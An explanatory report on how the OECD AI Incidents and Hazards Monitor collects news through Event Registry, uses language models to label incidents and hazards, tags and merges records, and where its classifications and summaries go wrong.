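# How the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds and classifies incidents in the news

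## What the monitor looks for and where its news comes from

The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is a public database of harms and dangers involving artificial intelligence, which software compiles daily from news reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, launched it in 2023 as the AI Incidents Monitor. Each entry has a title, a short summary, labels such as the type of harm and the country, and a list of the articles it is based on.

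The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, captured on 2 December 2026, credits the monitor to the OECD.AI expert group on AI incidents, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy. OECD.AI is the organisation's online observatory of AI policy. The OECD formally set up the expert group in January 2023 to work on the monitor and on a common framework for reporting incidents. In its launch post, the OECD said it wanted the monitor to provide real-time evidence for policy and regulation and to inform the reporting framework, since some countries may require companies to report incidents while others leave reporting voluntary.

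News was a practical starting point, but the OECD accepts that press reports probably capture only some of what happens. In December 2026 it was still planning to add open submissions, court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, so a record is stronger evidence that the press reported an event than that it happened as described.

### Incidents and hazards

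The definitions come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which the OECD published in May of that year. An AI incident is an occurrence, single or drawn out, in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" causes harm, whether directly or at one remove. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

- (a) injury to people or harm to their health, whether to one person or a group;
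- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, workers' rights and intellectual property;
- (d) damage to property, to communities or to the environment.

An AI hazard is an occurrence, such as a near miss, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

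The categories are broader than they look. Perset and Aranda put psychological harm under (a), disinformation and damage to a person's reputation under (c), and financial loss under (d), as a harm to property. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, and an AI system can cause an incident before anyone deploys it, for instance if its developer infringes copyright while training it.

Suppose a welfare agency uses a model trained on past claims to score claimants for fraud risk. Acting on the scores, the agency stops payments to several hundred families who have done nothing wrong. The families lose money, so this is an incident under (d). If the model gives people higher risk scores because of their nationality, it is also an incident under (c). If an auditor instead finds the fault during a trial, before the agency has stopped any payments, the event is a hazard, because nobody has lost anything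 but somebody plausibly would have. A report that the agency has merely bought the software is harder to classify, because the definition sets no probability threshold for "plausibly". AIM uses language models to make these judgements from the text of the news.

### How Event Registry turns articles into events

AIM gets the news its models judge, including the welfare story, from Event Registry, a commercial news-monitoring service. The news arrives as events, which are clusters of articles about the same happening. The fullest descriptions of how Event Registry forms these clusters are in papers from 2014 and 2015, when it was a research system. The steps below follow those papers, and the thresholds in today's service may differ.

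The first step is to collect news articles. *Event Registry* (Leban, Fortuna and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that collected between 100,000 and 200,000 articles a day from around 75,000 news sources.

Next, the software annotates each article by linking mentions of people, places, organisations and ordinary things to Wikipedia pages. Event Registry's *What are concepts?* defines a concept as any word or set of words that has such a page. The linking uses context, so "Apple" in a story about phones is linked to the company, not the fruit. It also works across languages. *News Across Languages* (Rupnik, Muhič and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the Spanish "avión", which receives the same concept as the English "plane". AIM's entry filter depends on these annotations.

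Clustering comes third, separately for each language. The software turns an article into a list of numbers, one per term. A term's number is high if the article uses it often and few other recent articles use it at all: the software multiplies the term's count in the article by $\log(N/DF)$, where $N$ is the number of articles in the collection and $DF$ the number containing the term. To compare an article's list $x$ with the average list $c$ of an existing cluster, it takes the cosine of the angle between them,

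$$\cos(x,c)=\frac{x\cdot c}{\|x\|\,\|c\|},$$

which is 0 when they share no terms and 1 when they use the same terms in the same proportions. The article joins the most similar cluster if the cosine is above a threshold, which Rupnik and colleagues set at 0.4. Otherwise it starts a new cluster. They also removed a cluster from the process once its oldest article was more than four days old, so a follow-up a week later could not join the original story.

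A cluster becomes an event only when it is big enough. *Cross-lingual detection of world events from news articles*, another 2014 paper by Leban, Fortuna and colleagues, required five articles after near-identical copies were discarded. If a regional newspaper breaks the welfare story and twenty others reprint the same agency copy, the cluster may still be too small. By 2015 the minimum varied by language. The present minimum is unclear, because Event Registry's *What are events?* describes an event as a collection of "one or more" articles and, in the next sentence, as something that multiple sources report.

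The last step links clusters across languages. For each article in a cluster, Rupnik and colleagues' system found the ten most similar articles in every other language, using a mapping learned from Wikipedia pages on the same subject in different languages. The clusters containing those articles became candidates. A classifier then predicted whether each candidate described the same event as the original cluster, based on how many similar articles the two clusters shared, how far their concepts overlapped, whether they had the same location and how close they were in time.

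To test this, two annotators labelled 808 pairs of clusters in English, German and Spanish, about half of them true matches. The classifier was right on 89.2% of pairs with every feature available, 88.5% with the concepts alone and 78.3% with the article similarities alone. With article similarities alone, it found 91.3% of the true matches among pairs with 20 or more articles in total, but only 57.5% among smaller pairs. Rupnik and colleagues did not publish the same split for the full set of features, which would presumably do better. Still, a minor story in two languages is the most likely to reach AIM as two events. The test also covered only three languages, all with plenty of material to learn from, so it doesn't show how accurate the classifier is in languages such as Korean or Arabic.

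### The Jožef Stefan Institute

Event Registry and AIM both originated at the Jožef Stefan Institute, a research institute in Ljubljana, Slovenia. Gregor Leban, Blaž Fortuna, Janez Brank and Marko Grobelnik, who wrote the 2014 papers, all worked there. The company started in 2017 as a spin-off from the institute's AI laboratory, according to *Event Registry*, a set of slides by Leban, its chief executive.

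Grobelnik has ties to the monitor's news supplier, the expert group and the monitor's technical development. Event Registry's *Our Story* (2018) lists Grobelnik as the company's co-founder and president. Perset and Aranda name Grobelnik as one of the expert group's four co-chairs, alongside officials from the European Commission, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House. The OECD's speaker biography, *Marko Grobelnik*, describes the laboratory that Grobelnik co-leads as the "core technical partner" of the OECD.AI observatory. In October 2024, *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*, a Slovenian-language paper by Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, presented AIM as a fully automatic system that the institute had helped the OECD design and build, with Event Registry as the source of news.

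Such a partnership makes sense, because few groups had a working multilingual event detector, and people who know its quirks are well placed to build on it. But the OECD's method page doesn't mention that a co-founder of the aggregator had co-chaired the group developing the monitor. It describes the outlets and news aggregators behind AIM's articles as third parties with which the OECD "has no affiliation", which may be accurate as a statement about legal entities. The connection also matters for the evidence, since the accuracy figures above come from the people who built Event Registry.

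### The tag that lets a story in

For AIM, the OECD retrieves only Event Registry events tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day. The method page gives five examples of these concepts: artificial intelligence, machine learning, generative AI, self-driving car and facial recognition. It introduces them with "including", which implies a longer list, but does not provide that list.

If thirty newspapers cover the welfare agency story, Event Registry can easily group their articles into an event. The articles refer to "the system", "a computer program" and "an algorithm that flagged families for fraud", as reporters often do when an official has told them no more than that. Event Registry tags the event with concepts such as welfare, fraud and algorithm, all of which have Wikipedia pages. AIM receives the event if "algorithm" is on the OECD's list. Otherwise, AIM never receives it,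 so no language model can detect that a trained model was making the decisions.

One article that uses the words "machine learning" might be enough for the event to be retrieved, though this is uncertain. Event Registry builds an event's tags from the concepts in all its articles and, in Leban and colleagues' design, weights them by how often they appear. A single mention among thirty articles would get a low weight, and the OECD does not state a minimum weight for retrieval. In 2015, Rupnik and colleagues could annotate only a subset of articles because annotating them all required too much computation. Whether that limit still applies is undocumented.

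The filter is inconsistent with the OECD's broad understanding of AI. *Event Registry data*, the OECD's archived account of the method used before November 2024 (captured in July 2026), treats an AI system as present whenever part of a decision-making process passes to an algorithm, and even a very simple statistical credit-scoring system qualifies. The welfare model would easily qualify too. The current definition is somewhat tighter, requiring a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, but a model trained on past claims also meets it. The case can therefore meet the definitions of both AI and an incident and still be excluded because of the words reporters used.

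Event Registry advises customers who get fewer results than they expect to search by keyword instead, especially where a concept is ambiguous or hard to recognise. The OECD doesn't mention using keyword search alongside the tags. A missing tag is also harder to notice than a wrong one, because the later stages can throw out an irrelevant event that carries an AI tag but can't recover a relevant one that never reached them. Chatbot stories hardly ever lack the tag. The stories most at risk are probably those about older scoring and matching systems in public administration, which the press seldom calls AI.

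### How much news, and in which languages

The OECD's figures for the feed are inconsistent. According to the launch post, AIM scans 150,000 news sources and collects over a million stories a day. The archived method gives 150,000 as the number of English articles that Event Registry processes daily, while the current method gives it as the number of articles without specifying a language. Event Registry's home page, *Use the power of AI to turn news content into actionable insights*, also uses the figure for sources.

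| Account | Date | Sources | Articles a day | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leban and colleagues | 2014 | about 75,000 | 100,000–200,000 | 4 processed |
| Rupnik and colleagues | 2015 | about 100,000 | about 200,000 in one passage, 430,000 in another | 24 compared |
| Leban, company slides | undated | not given | about 500,000 | 35 |
| OECD, launch post | 2023 | 150,000 | over 1 million | not given |
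| OECD, archived method | captured July 2026 | not given | over 150,000 | English |
| Event Registry, home page | captured August 2026 | over 150,000 | not given | over 60 |
| OECD, current method | captured 2 December 2026 | not given | over 150,000 | not given |

A total of 150,000 articles would mean one per source per day and a smaller feed than the research system had in 2015, which seems unlikely because the service has since added sources and languages. The most likely explanation is that 150,000 was a count of English articles and the OECD dropped the word "English" when it rewrote the page. This is a guess, and it would mean that English makes up only about 15% of a million daily stories, compared with half of all articles in 2014. The figures might also count different things, such as articles before and after the removal of duplicates. None of them is reliable enough for calculating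 a rate of incidents per article.

AIM reads articles in languages other than the four in its search form's language filter, which were Arabic, English, French and German when the form was captured on 27 September 2026. The archived method mentions only English, and the current one mentions no languages. The OECD's record *OpenAI’s New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks*, captured in April 2026, concerns the tendency of two OpenAI models to make things up. The first eight articles it lists are Korean, followed by Chinese, Spanish and English ones, all from April 2025. Each has its own AI-generated explanation of how AIM classified it.

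AIM has therefore classified articles in at least three languages that the form does not offer. There is no documentation of what the filter actually selects or of all the languages in the feed.

A Korean article in a record doesn't prove that a story can enter AIM through Korean coverage alone, because Event Registry may have linked a Korean cluster to an English one. The English articles could then have supplied the AI tag and brought the Korean articles in with them. A record with only Korean articles would be better evidence, but it still wouldn't show how reliably Event Registry recognises AI concepts in Korean. Neither the company nor the OECD gives any figures on this.

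## How an event is labelled an incident, a hazard or neither

Most events with an AI tag concern products, investment or politics and harm no one. AIM has to pick out the few that fit the OECD's definitions of an incident or a hazard. It switched to a very different method in November 2024, and the only published test results are for the old one.

### The detector used before November 2024

The old method worked on single sentences. According to the OECD's archived account, captured in July 2026, software first found the companies, products, people and other entities in a sentence. For each pair of entities, a model then judged whether the sentence expressed an AI incident involving both. The account gives the example of a sentence about a Tesla that, with Autopilot on, failed to stop at a junction, hit a parked car and killed a man. Tesla and Autopilot form one pair, and Autopilot and the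 dead man form another.

The developers built the model on RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large body of English text. The software put markers around the two entities and noted the type of each, such as organisation or product. RoBERTa converted the marked sentence into embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing text, and a final layer used the embeddings at the markers to calculate the probability of an incident. At this stage, "incident" also included potential harm and "deviations from expected performance". A second model then separated out the hazards.

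A detector that judges one sentence at a time can miss a connection that spans several sentences. In the welfare story, a reporter might describe the fraud model in the second paragraph and the families who lost their payments in the sixth. If no sentence mentions both, the detector has little evidence that they are connected.

For training, the developers used 766 examples of incidents and 996 counterexamples, which they chose to be close in meaning to the real ones. For validation they used 245 incidents and 94 counterexamples. The detector had a precision of 89% and a recall of 90%, meaning that 89% of the examples it flagged were incidents and that it flagged 90% of the incidents. Its F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, was 90%:

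$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The detector's published scores are less impressive than they seem, because incidents made up 72% of the validation set. A program that called every example an incident would have had a precision of 72%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 84%. If the published scores describe the incident class, the detector wrongly labelled about 27 of the 94 counterexamples (29%) as incidents.

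False alarms matter much more in a news feed than in the test because incidents are rare there. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 examples are real incidents, and the detector finds 18 of them but also flags 29% of the other 980. That adds 284 false alarms, so only 6% of what it flags is correct. This figure is too pessimistic, since the test's counterexamples were deliberately hard and most AI news looks nothing like an incident. But even with a false-alarm rate of 3%, precision would be only 38%. The archived account reports no test on ordinary news, so the detector's actual precision there is unknown.

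### The current classifier

The current method, as the OECD describes it on the page captured on 2 December 2026, uses general-purpose language models from OpenAI to sort events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, reads Event Registry's summary of each event and removes the events that seem unrelated. GPT-4o, a larger model, then classifies the rest again.

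Running GPT-4o mini first saves money but limits recall. GPT-4o can correct the smaller model's false alarms, but the OECD describes no way to recover an event that GPT-4o mini has rejected. GPT-4o mini's decision also depends heavily on the summary. If the summary of the welfare story covers the stopped payments and a minister's apology but leaves out the fraud model, GPT-4o mini is likely to reject the event, even if half the articles describe the fraud model in detail.

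The models then repeat the same two-step process on each article, using its content instead of the summary. The event takes the most common label among its articles. In the OECD's example, the models first label an event an incident, but then label two of its three articles as hazards, so the event becomes a hazard. If they label none of the articles as an incident or a hazard, the event becomes "unrelated".

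The OECD doesn't explain how AIM breaks a tie, such as when an event has one incident article and one hazard article. It is also unclear how "unrelated" articles count. Suppose the welfare event has 20 articles, with 12 labelled unrelated, five labelled incidents and three labelled hazards. If all 20 count, "unrelated" wins and AIM drops the event. But then the OECD would hardly need a separate rule for events in which no article qualifies. The more natural reading is that only the eight qualifying articles count, so the event remains an incident.

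On that reading, a single flagged article is enough to keep an event in AIM, so heavily covered events have more chances of being kept. Suppose, for illustration, that the models wrongly flag 5% of irrelevant articles and that their mistakes are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm is then $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, for an irrelevant event with 20 articles, and 23% for one with five. Mistakes on articles that share much of their wording won't be independent, which would lower both figures. An irrelevant event must also get past the summary stage first.

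### One record, three labels

The multilingual record on hallucinations, or made-up statements, by OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models also shows how much the article labels can vary. OpenAI released both models in April 2025. The summary gives hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, significantly higher than before. In the OECD's capture of 25 April 2026, AIM labels the record a hazard, on the grounds that nobody had reported actual harm but the errors could do damage in critical applications.

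The record lists 64 articles, each with its own AI-generated explanation, or rationale. A count of the labels in those rationales gives the following:

| Subject of the article | Hazard | Incident | Complementary Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, including two news round-ups | 22 | 15 | 18 | 55 |
| Working out where a photograph was taken | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| o3's disputed benchmark scores | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
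| All articles | 24 | 19 | 21 | 64 |

Hazard is the most common label among the articles, so the record's label is consistent with the voting rule. But well under half of the articles have that label, and if two of those had been labelled Complementary Information instead, that category would have led by 23 to 22.

The hallucination articles mostly report the same facts, so much of the disagreement must come from how the models apply the definitions. In several incident rationales, a false output counts as harm in itself. The rationale for an article from the Korean broadcaster WOW TV treats the harm as having already happened because somebody had measured the hallucination rates. Other rationales rely on background details. The models labelled an article from Xataka, a Spanish technology site, an incident because it mentioned court documents that cited invented cases. The article appeared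 within a week of the release, so those documents almost certainly came from earlier models. Hazard seems the best label under the OECD's definition, since a high error rate on a test hasn't harmed anyone yet.

Near-identical articles can get different labels. On 20 April 2025, the Chinese sites Phoenix and cnBeta ran stories with almost the same headline, about o3 becoming "crazier" as it grew stronger. The monitor labelled the Phoenix story an incident and the cnBeta story a hazard.

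The six articles about photographs don't belong in the record. They describe people using the new models to find out where strangers' pictures were taken, a privacy problem unrelated to hallucination. Four of the six were labelled incidents, so they might have produced a separate incident record. Instead, they are in a record labelled a hazard, and its summary doesn't mention them.

The tally only approximates the vote. AIM takes a separate vote for each event, and a record can combine several events, so the 64 articles may not all have been counted in the same vote. The software may also have written or rewritten the rationales after April 2025.

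### Categories missing from the documentation

The OECD's method has no category called Complementary Information. Judging by the rationales, the label is for articles that add context or follow up on an earlier event without reporting a new incident or hazard. The label is sensible, because a story about a new model's test scores is clearly related to AI risk, but the documentation doesn't explain how it affects the vote. The article stage is supposed to ensure that every article in an event is relevant, yet all 21 of these articles stayed in the o3 record.

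Later in 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) also labelled some stories as incidents when the AI systems had prevented or exposed harm. Its front page, as captured on 28 April 2026, includes a record about a South Korean securities firm whose AI blocked about 1,800 suspicious transactions a quarter. AIM labelled it an incident because the system had played a pivotal role in preventing harm. AIM also labelled as an incident a story about a tool that London's Metropolitan Police had used to uncover misconduct by officers. The capture of 21 June has a similar record from Taiwan, where facial recognition at cash machines had reduced fraud. These labels are plainly wrong, because an incident requires an AI system to lead to harm.

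By the OECD's capture of 12 November 2026, the rationales had also started to rule out "Beneficial Use". One defines this as AI preventing external harm, so the category was probably added to fix this kind of mistake. It may be working, since none of the 75 records at the top of four lists captured between 12 November and 6 December describes a purely protective use of AI. But the method page captured on 2 December still lists only incidents, hazards and unrelated events, so the documentation omits at least two of the categories the system uses.

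### Where a hazard begins

By definition, the danger in a hazard must come from an AI system, but some published hazards don't meet this condition. The June list includes China's export controls on indium, a metal used in optical chips for data centres. According to the rationale, no AI system malfunctioned, was misused or caused harm in the story, but the controls could disrupt the building of AI infrastructure. The threat here comes from a trade policy and affects the AI industry.

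The November lists have similar cases. Microsoft was lobbying against a proposed US ban on Chinese optical components for data centres, and AIM recorded a hazard because a foreign power might use the parts to steal data or disrupt services. The security concern is real but would be much the same in a data centre that ran no AI. Another hazard, in the OECD's capture of 22 November, concerns SpaceX's creditors, who feared that they couldn't recover AI chips pledged as collateral once the chips were in orbit.

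Forecasts are harder to judge. In the OECD's capture of 28 November, one event that AIM labels a hazard is a JP Morgan report that AI could displace up to 24 million knowledge workers over five years. AI would at least cause the harm in this case. But the reported event is a bank publishing a prediction, and if predictions count as hazards, the number of hazards depends partly on how often prominent people make predictions. AIM also recorded a hazard when the head of Germany's employment agency predicted 800,000 job losses over 15 years.

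The label changes when a named company cuts jobs. Qantas, the Australian airline, planned to cut 850 corporate jobs while outsourcing work to Accenture and making more use of AI. AIM called this an incident because it considered the job losses a violation of labour rights, but it didn't identify any right that Qantas had violated, and redundancies are often lawful. Harm to communities would be a better argument, though 850 jobs spread across a country may be too few for that. Perhaps AIM treated Qantas differently from JP Morgan because Qantas had announced definite cuts. But the German software company SAP was only considering layoffs, which by that logic should be a hazard, and AIM labelled that an incident too.

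The line between actual and potential harm shifts in other areas too:

- **Facial recognition.** In June, AIM labelled live facial recognition by police in Western Australia a hazard because nobody had reported harm. In November, it labelled the Metropolitan Police's phone-based version an incident, on the grounds that the use of the system already affected people's rights. Both stories were about police forces starting to use the technology and critics worrying about privacy and errors.
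- **A failed scam.** In the OECD's capture of 6 December, bank staff and police in Taiwan stop an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer who had used AI-generated photographs. AIM labels this an incident even though the rationale accepts that they averted the harm. The OECD's definition treats a near miss as a hazard.

These records are among the most doubtful, so they don't give an error rate. Many others in the same lists are straightforward, such as deepfake scams in which people lost money. But Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) also found the filters loose. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, they report that AIM lets in composite narratives, stories explaining a pattern and accounts of potential vulnerabilities, none of which is a discrete incident. Some of this is by design, although that doesn't explain the indium case. The OECD's definition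 of a hazard covers a "circumstance" as well as an event, and a monitor meant to give early warning should probably include some risks before anything has happened.

### Evidence on accuracy

The OECD doesn't appear to have published accuracy figures for the language-model classifier. There are none on the method page, in the abstract of the OECD's conference talk about the system, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), or in the abstract of its paper analysing the system's data, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026). The old detector's scores can't be used instead, because the new models do a different task with different definitions.

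*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which describes a dataset of AI incidents built from English and Chinese news, is probably the closest comparison. Its system first selects articles with AI keywords, and a language model then decides whether each article describes an AI risk. Language models can evidently do this part well, since the system had a precision of 95.5% and a recall of 97.2% on 2,000 articles that people had labelled.

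Distinguishing a concrete event from a general discussion of risk was harder. To count an article as describing an event, Zhang and colleagues required an identifiable actor, a type of incident, an AI system and either a time or a place. In a second random sample of 2,000 AI-related articles, human annotators found 193 that described events and 407 that only discussed risks. The system found 147 of the 193, a recall of 76%, with a precision of 90%.

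Discussions of risk therefore outnumbered events by about two to one in that sample. AIM has no such requirement, and its hazards include warnings from a pope, a spy chief and several financial regulators. Many of these warnings would probably count as discussion in RiskNet. How AIM treats such articles could affect its hazard count more than ordinary classification errors do. RiskNet's accuracy figures don't apply to AIM, because the two systems use different definitions and different news.

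The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a separate collection built from submissions and reviewed by human editors. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), the tracker's developer, Mylius, estimated from spot-checks that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. The tool has changed since then. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* says the tracker agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but the article with the evidence had not yet appeared. These comparisons also don't show how well the tracker would reject irrelevant news, the skill AIM needs most, because the AIID's editors have already decided what counts as an incident.

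Mylius's finding that commentary in the original reports contributed to misclassifications does bear on AIM. Mylius therefore had the model rate severity from a structured list of the reported harms, without the commentary. AIM's article stage uses the articles' content, including background and opinion, and the Xataka story shows how a remark about older cases can lead AIM to label a test result an incident.

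Outside researchers could run a basic test of AIM's precision without the OECD's help by having several people independently label a random sample of published records. Disagreements between the labellers would also show how much of the problem lies in the definitions. Measuring recall would require a sample of the events that the models rejected, but AIM publishes only the ones they kept.

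## How records are tagged, merged and kept up to date

After labelling an event an incident or a hazard, AIM describes it and checks whether an existing record already covers it. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, does most of this work. The OECD gives no accuracy figures for either task, but some mistakes are visible in the records.

### Writing the record

o3-mini writes each record's title and summary and fills in its metadata, the labels that let users filter and count records. It works from three of the event's articles, each from a different outlet. On the method page captured on 2 December 2026, the OECD explains that it ranks articles by their outlet's position within its own country, to balance popularity against fair geographical coverage. A leading Slovenian newspaper can therefore beat a middling American one with more readers.

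This favours prominent outlets over informative ones. For the welfare story, the three articles might come from two national broadcasters and a tabloid, while a specialist site's explanation of how the fraud model worked would have no influence on the record. The summary would then cover the families accurately but describe the AI only vaguely.

o3-mini writes all this when AIM adds the record, and the OECD describes no later revision. If the first reports say that 300 families lost their payments and an inquiry later finds 20,000, the summary presumably still says 300.

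The labels largely follow a scheme for reporting incidents that Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They compared four existing schemes, including those of AIM and the AIID, and reduced 88 possible criteria to 29. Seven are mandatory: the title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. Perset and colleagues wanted AIM to tag incidents from the media with the same criteria.

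AIM does so only in part. Its lists have no separate fields for the name of the AI system, the organisation behind it or the amount of harm, although the summaries often include this information. The fields it does have are often empty. The table shows how many of the top 20 records in each of the OECD's lists captured on 21 June 2026 and 28 November had each field filled in.

| Field | What it covers | June | November |
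|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles | OECD principles at stake, such as fairness | 18 | 18 |
| Industries | Sector involved | 20 | 16 |
| Affected stakeholders | People or bodies harmed or at risk | 17 | 17 |
| Harm types | Physical, psychological, economic and others | 17 | 18 |
| AI system task | What the AI does, such as content generation | 18 | 11 |
| Business function | Part of an organisation's work, such as logistics | 10 | 3 |
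| Autonomy level | How far the system acts without a human | 11 | 1 |
| Severity | "AI incident" or "AI hazard" | 20 | 0 |

Eight of 20 records on 12 November still had an autonomy level, so it became rare within about two weeks. The mix of stories may explain some of this, but a change to the system seems more likely. Anyone who filters recent records by autonomy level will miss most of them.

In June, the severity field only repeated whether a record was an incident or a hazard, although Perset and colleagues' framework has five levels, from hazard to disaster. The field no longer appeared in the lists captured on 12 and 28 November, though the OECD's method page still includes severity among the metadata. Harm types partly make up for this, with separate labels for death and injury. But AIM also applies these labels to hazards, so a search for deaths has to exclude hazards. In June, for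 example, an Argentine plan to allow self-driving cars on a highway had both labels, although nobody had been hurt.

Similar events can also get different labels. In November, AIM recorded three incidents of people using smart glasses to cheat in exams. It listed reputational harm for South Korean school exams, harm to the public interest for a Portuguese medical exam, and both of these and harm to human rights for Korean language tests. Some of this variation is defensible because the language-test story also involved criminal groups and phishing. Still, a count of incidents by harm type would put the school and medical cases in different categories, even though the conduct was much the same.

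### The earlier tagger

Before November 2024, AIM tagged incidents with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller and faster version of RoBERTa, the model it used to detect them. According to the OECD's archived account, captured on 10 July 2026, DistilRoBERTa processed the sentence in which RoBERTa had detected an incident and the next two sentences. It then assigned one harm level, such as death or hazard, one type of harm, and one or more harmed groups.

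The tagger's F1 scores were 76% for harm level, 67% for harmed groups and 57% for harm type. For harm level and harm type, the tagger chose one option per incident, so each mistake counted as both a false alarm for the chosen option and a miss for the correct one. The F1 scores for these two categories therefore equal the share of correct answers, which means the tagger got the type of harm wrong 43% of the time.

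Part of the problem was that the tagger could give only one type of harm, while a deepfake advert, for example, can both damage an actor's reputation and take money from buyers. o3-mini can give several types and reads articles instead of three sentences, so it probably does better, but no published scores confirm this.

### Two summaries with the wrong year

In the OECD's capture of 12 November 2026, AIM's summary of the South Korean school story says the authorities detected four cases of cheating with smart glasses in 2023, but the cases are from 2026. *중·고교 내신시험도 ‘AI 안경’에 뚫렸다…교육부 전수조사 4건 적발* (박, 2026), a report in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, describes an education ministry survey of 5,679 schools covering the 2026 school year, which found one case in a middle school and three in high schools. *내신도 AI 안경 커닝 4건… 수능 땐 착용만 해도 ‘무효 처리’* (서울신문, 2026), from the daily Seoul Shinmun, places two of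 the cases in Seoul and one each in Jeonbuk and Jeju, and reports that the students received zero marks. AIM's summary gives the same places and punishment, and only the year is wrong.

The capture of 28 November has a similar error. According to AIM's summary, South Korea had over 1,000 personal data breaches in the first ten months of 2023, more than double the previous year. 이데일리's *1~10월 개인정보 유출 신고, 전년比 2.3배…긴급 대응체계 가동* (2026), from the business daily Edaily, gives 1,019 reported breaches for January to October 2026, 2.3 times the total for all of 2025. The figures also don't fit 2023. 최 (2026), in *두 달 전 신고했는데 조사 시작도 안해"⋯AI 해킹 대응 '병목' 심각*, an article on the news site iNews24, puts the annual totals at 167 in 2022 and 447 in 2025, so 1,019 is about six times the 2022 total and 2.3 times the 2025 total.

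The most likely cause is the phrase "this year", which both Seoul Shinmun and Edaily use. o3-mini's training data ends in 2023, so it may interpret "this year" as 2023 unless its input includes the date. If AIM doesn't already give the model each article's publication date, adding it might be an easy fix.

Both records have the correct month and year in their separate date field, so the errors don't affect counts by date, but they do affect anyone who quotes or searches the summaries. These are two clear errors among the 40 records at the top of the two November lists. The other 38 may contain mistakes that are harder to spot than a wrong year.

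### How AIM looks for duplicates

Before publishing a new record, AIM compares the record's summary with those of existing records. It converts each summary into an embedding and measures the cosine similarity between embeddings. Event Registry's research system applied the same measure to lists of term weights, but embeddings can also match texts that express the same thing in different words.

Real embeddings usually contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a new summary of the welfare story has the embedding (3, 4, 0), an existing record of the same story has (4, 3, 0), and a record of a deepfake scam has (0, 3, 4). Each has a length of 5. The similarity between the two welfare summaries is

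$$\frac{3\times4+4\times3+0\times0}{5\times5}=0.96,$$

while the similarity between the new summary and the scam is 12/25, or 0.48.

AIM selects the ten existing summaries most similar to the new event, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with it. If none does, AIM creates a new record. This way, o3-mini doesn't have to compare each event with more than 19,000 records, but it can't choose the right record if that record isn't among the ten. The right record is most likely to be left out when the subject is common, such as deepfake scams. The OECD doesn't name the embedding model or explain how alike two events must be for o3-mini to combine them.

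The search for the nearest records can work well. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested a similar search on the AIID, where editors link each new report to an incident by hand. They used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents and held back 475 reports for testing. Their best embedding model put the right incident among the top ten for 99.0% of the test reports, and among the top three for 98.2%. With titles alone, the top-ten figure was 85.5%. For BM25, a standard method based on shared words, it was only 66.6% even with the full text.

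AIM's short summaries shouldn't hurt its search much, since Russo and colleagues' model did slightly better on reports with shorter descriptions. Other differences make AIM's task harder. Russo and colleagues trained their model further on AIID reports, whereas the OECD mentions no such training, and AIM has more than 20 times as many records to search. More importantly, every report in Russo and colleagues' test had a matching incident, so the test measures how well the search finds a match, but not how often a system would wrongly merge a new event into an old record. AIM uses o3-mini to decide whether to merge, and the photograph articles in the record on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini show that AIM can group articles wrongly.

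Two records from 19 June 2026 show how hard the decision can be. According to one, AI companies trained music generators on millions of copyrighted songs without permission, and Warner, Sony and Universal had sued. According to the other, AI companies used millions of songs by Australian and New Zealand artists, including Kylie Minogue and Lorde, without permission or payment.

If the companies used the same collections of songs, both records describe one act of copying, reported in two countries. If the records concern different companies or datasets, AIM was right to keep them apart. Neither summary names an AI company, so o3-mini may have had too little information to decide. It may also never have compared the two records. AIM checks new events against existing records, but the OECD doesn't explain what happens when two similar events arrive in the same daily run.

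The split also affects the labels. AIM lists the affected stakeholders as "Business" and "Other" in the lawsuit record but as "Workers" in the Australian one, so a search for harm to workers would find only the second. Neither record has the label for human or fundamental rights, although AIM's rationale for each relies on a violation of intellectual property rights.

AIM handled the November exam stories better. The cheating in South Korean schools, the language-test scandal and the Portuguese case are plainly different events, and AIM kept them separate even though their summaries have a lot in common.

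### When a story comes back

AIM runs every day on events between one and four days old. This gives newspapers time to cover a story and Event Registry time to group the articles. AIM keeps adding articles to an event for four days after it happened. The OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

Suppose newspapers report the welfare agency's mistakes in March 2026, and the agency's director goes on trial in March 2027. AIM will have stopped adding articles to the original event long before the trial. Event Registry will probably treat the trial as a new event, which AIM will retrieve if it has an AI tag. Articles about the trial will describe the stopped payments as background, so the classifier may well label the new event an incident too.

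The duplicate check is the last step that could connect the two. The OECD mentions no age limit for existing records, so the 2026 record could be among the ten nearest. But the new summary would mostly be about the director, the charges and the court, while the old one would be about the families. If o3-mini treats them as different events, AIM will count one harm as two incidents, a year apart. Reports under Perset and colleagues' framework would avoid the wrong year because they give the date on which an incident was first known to occur.

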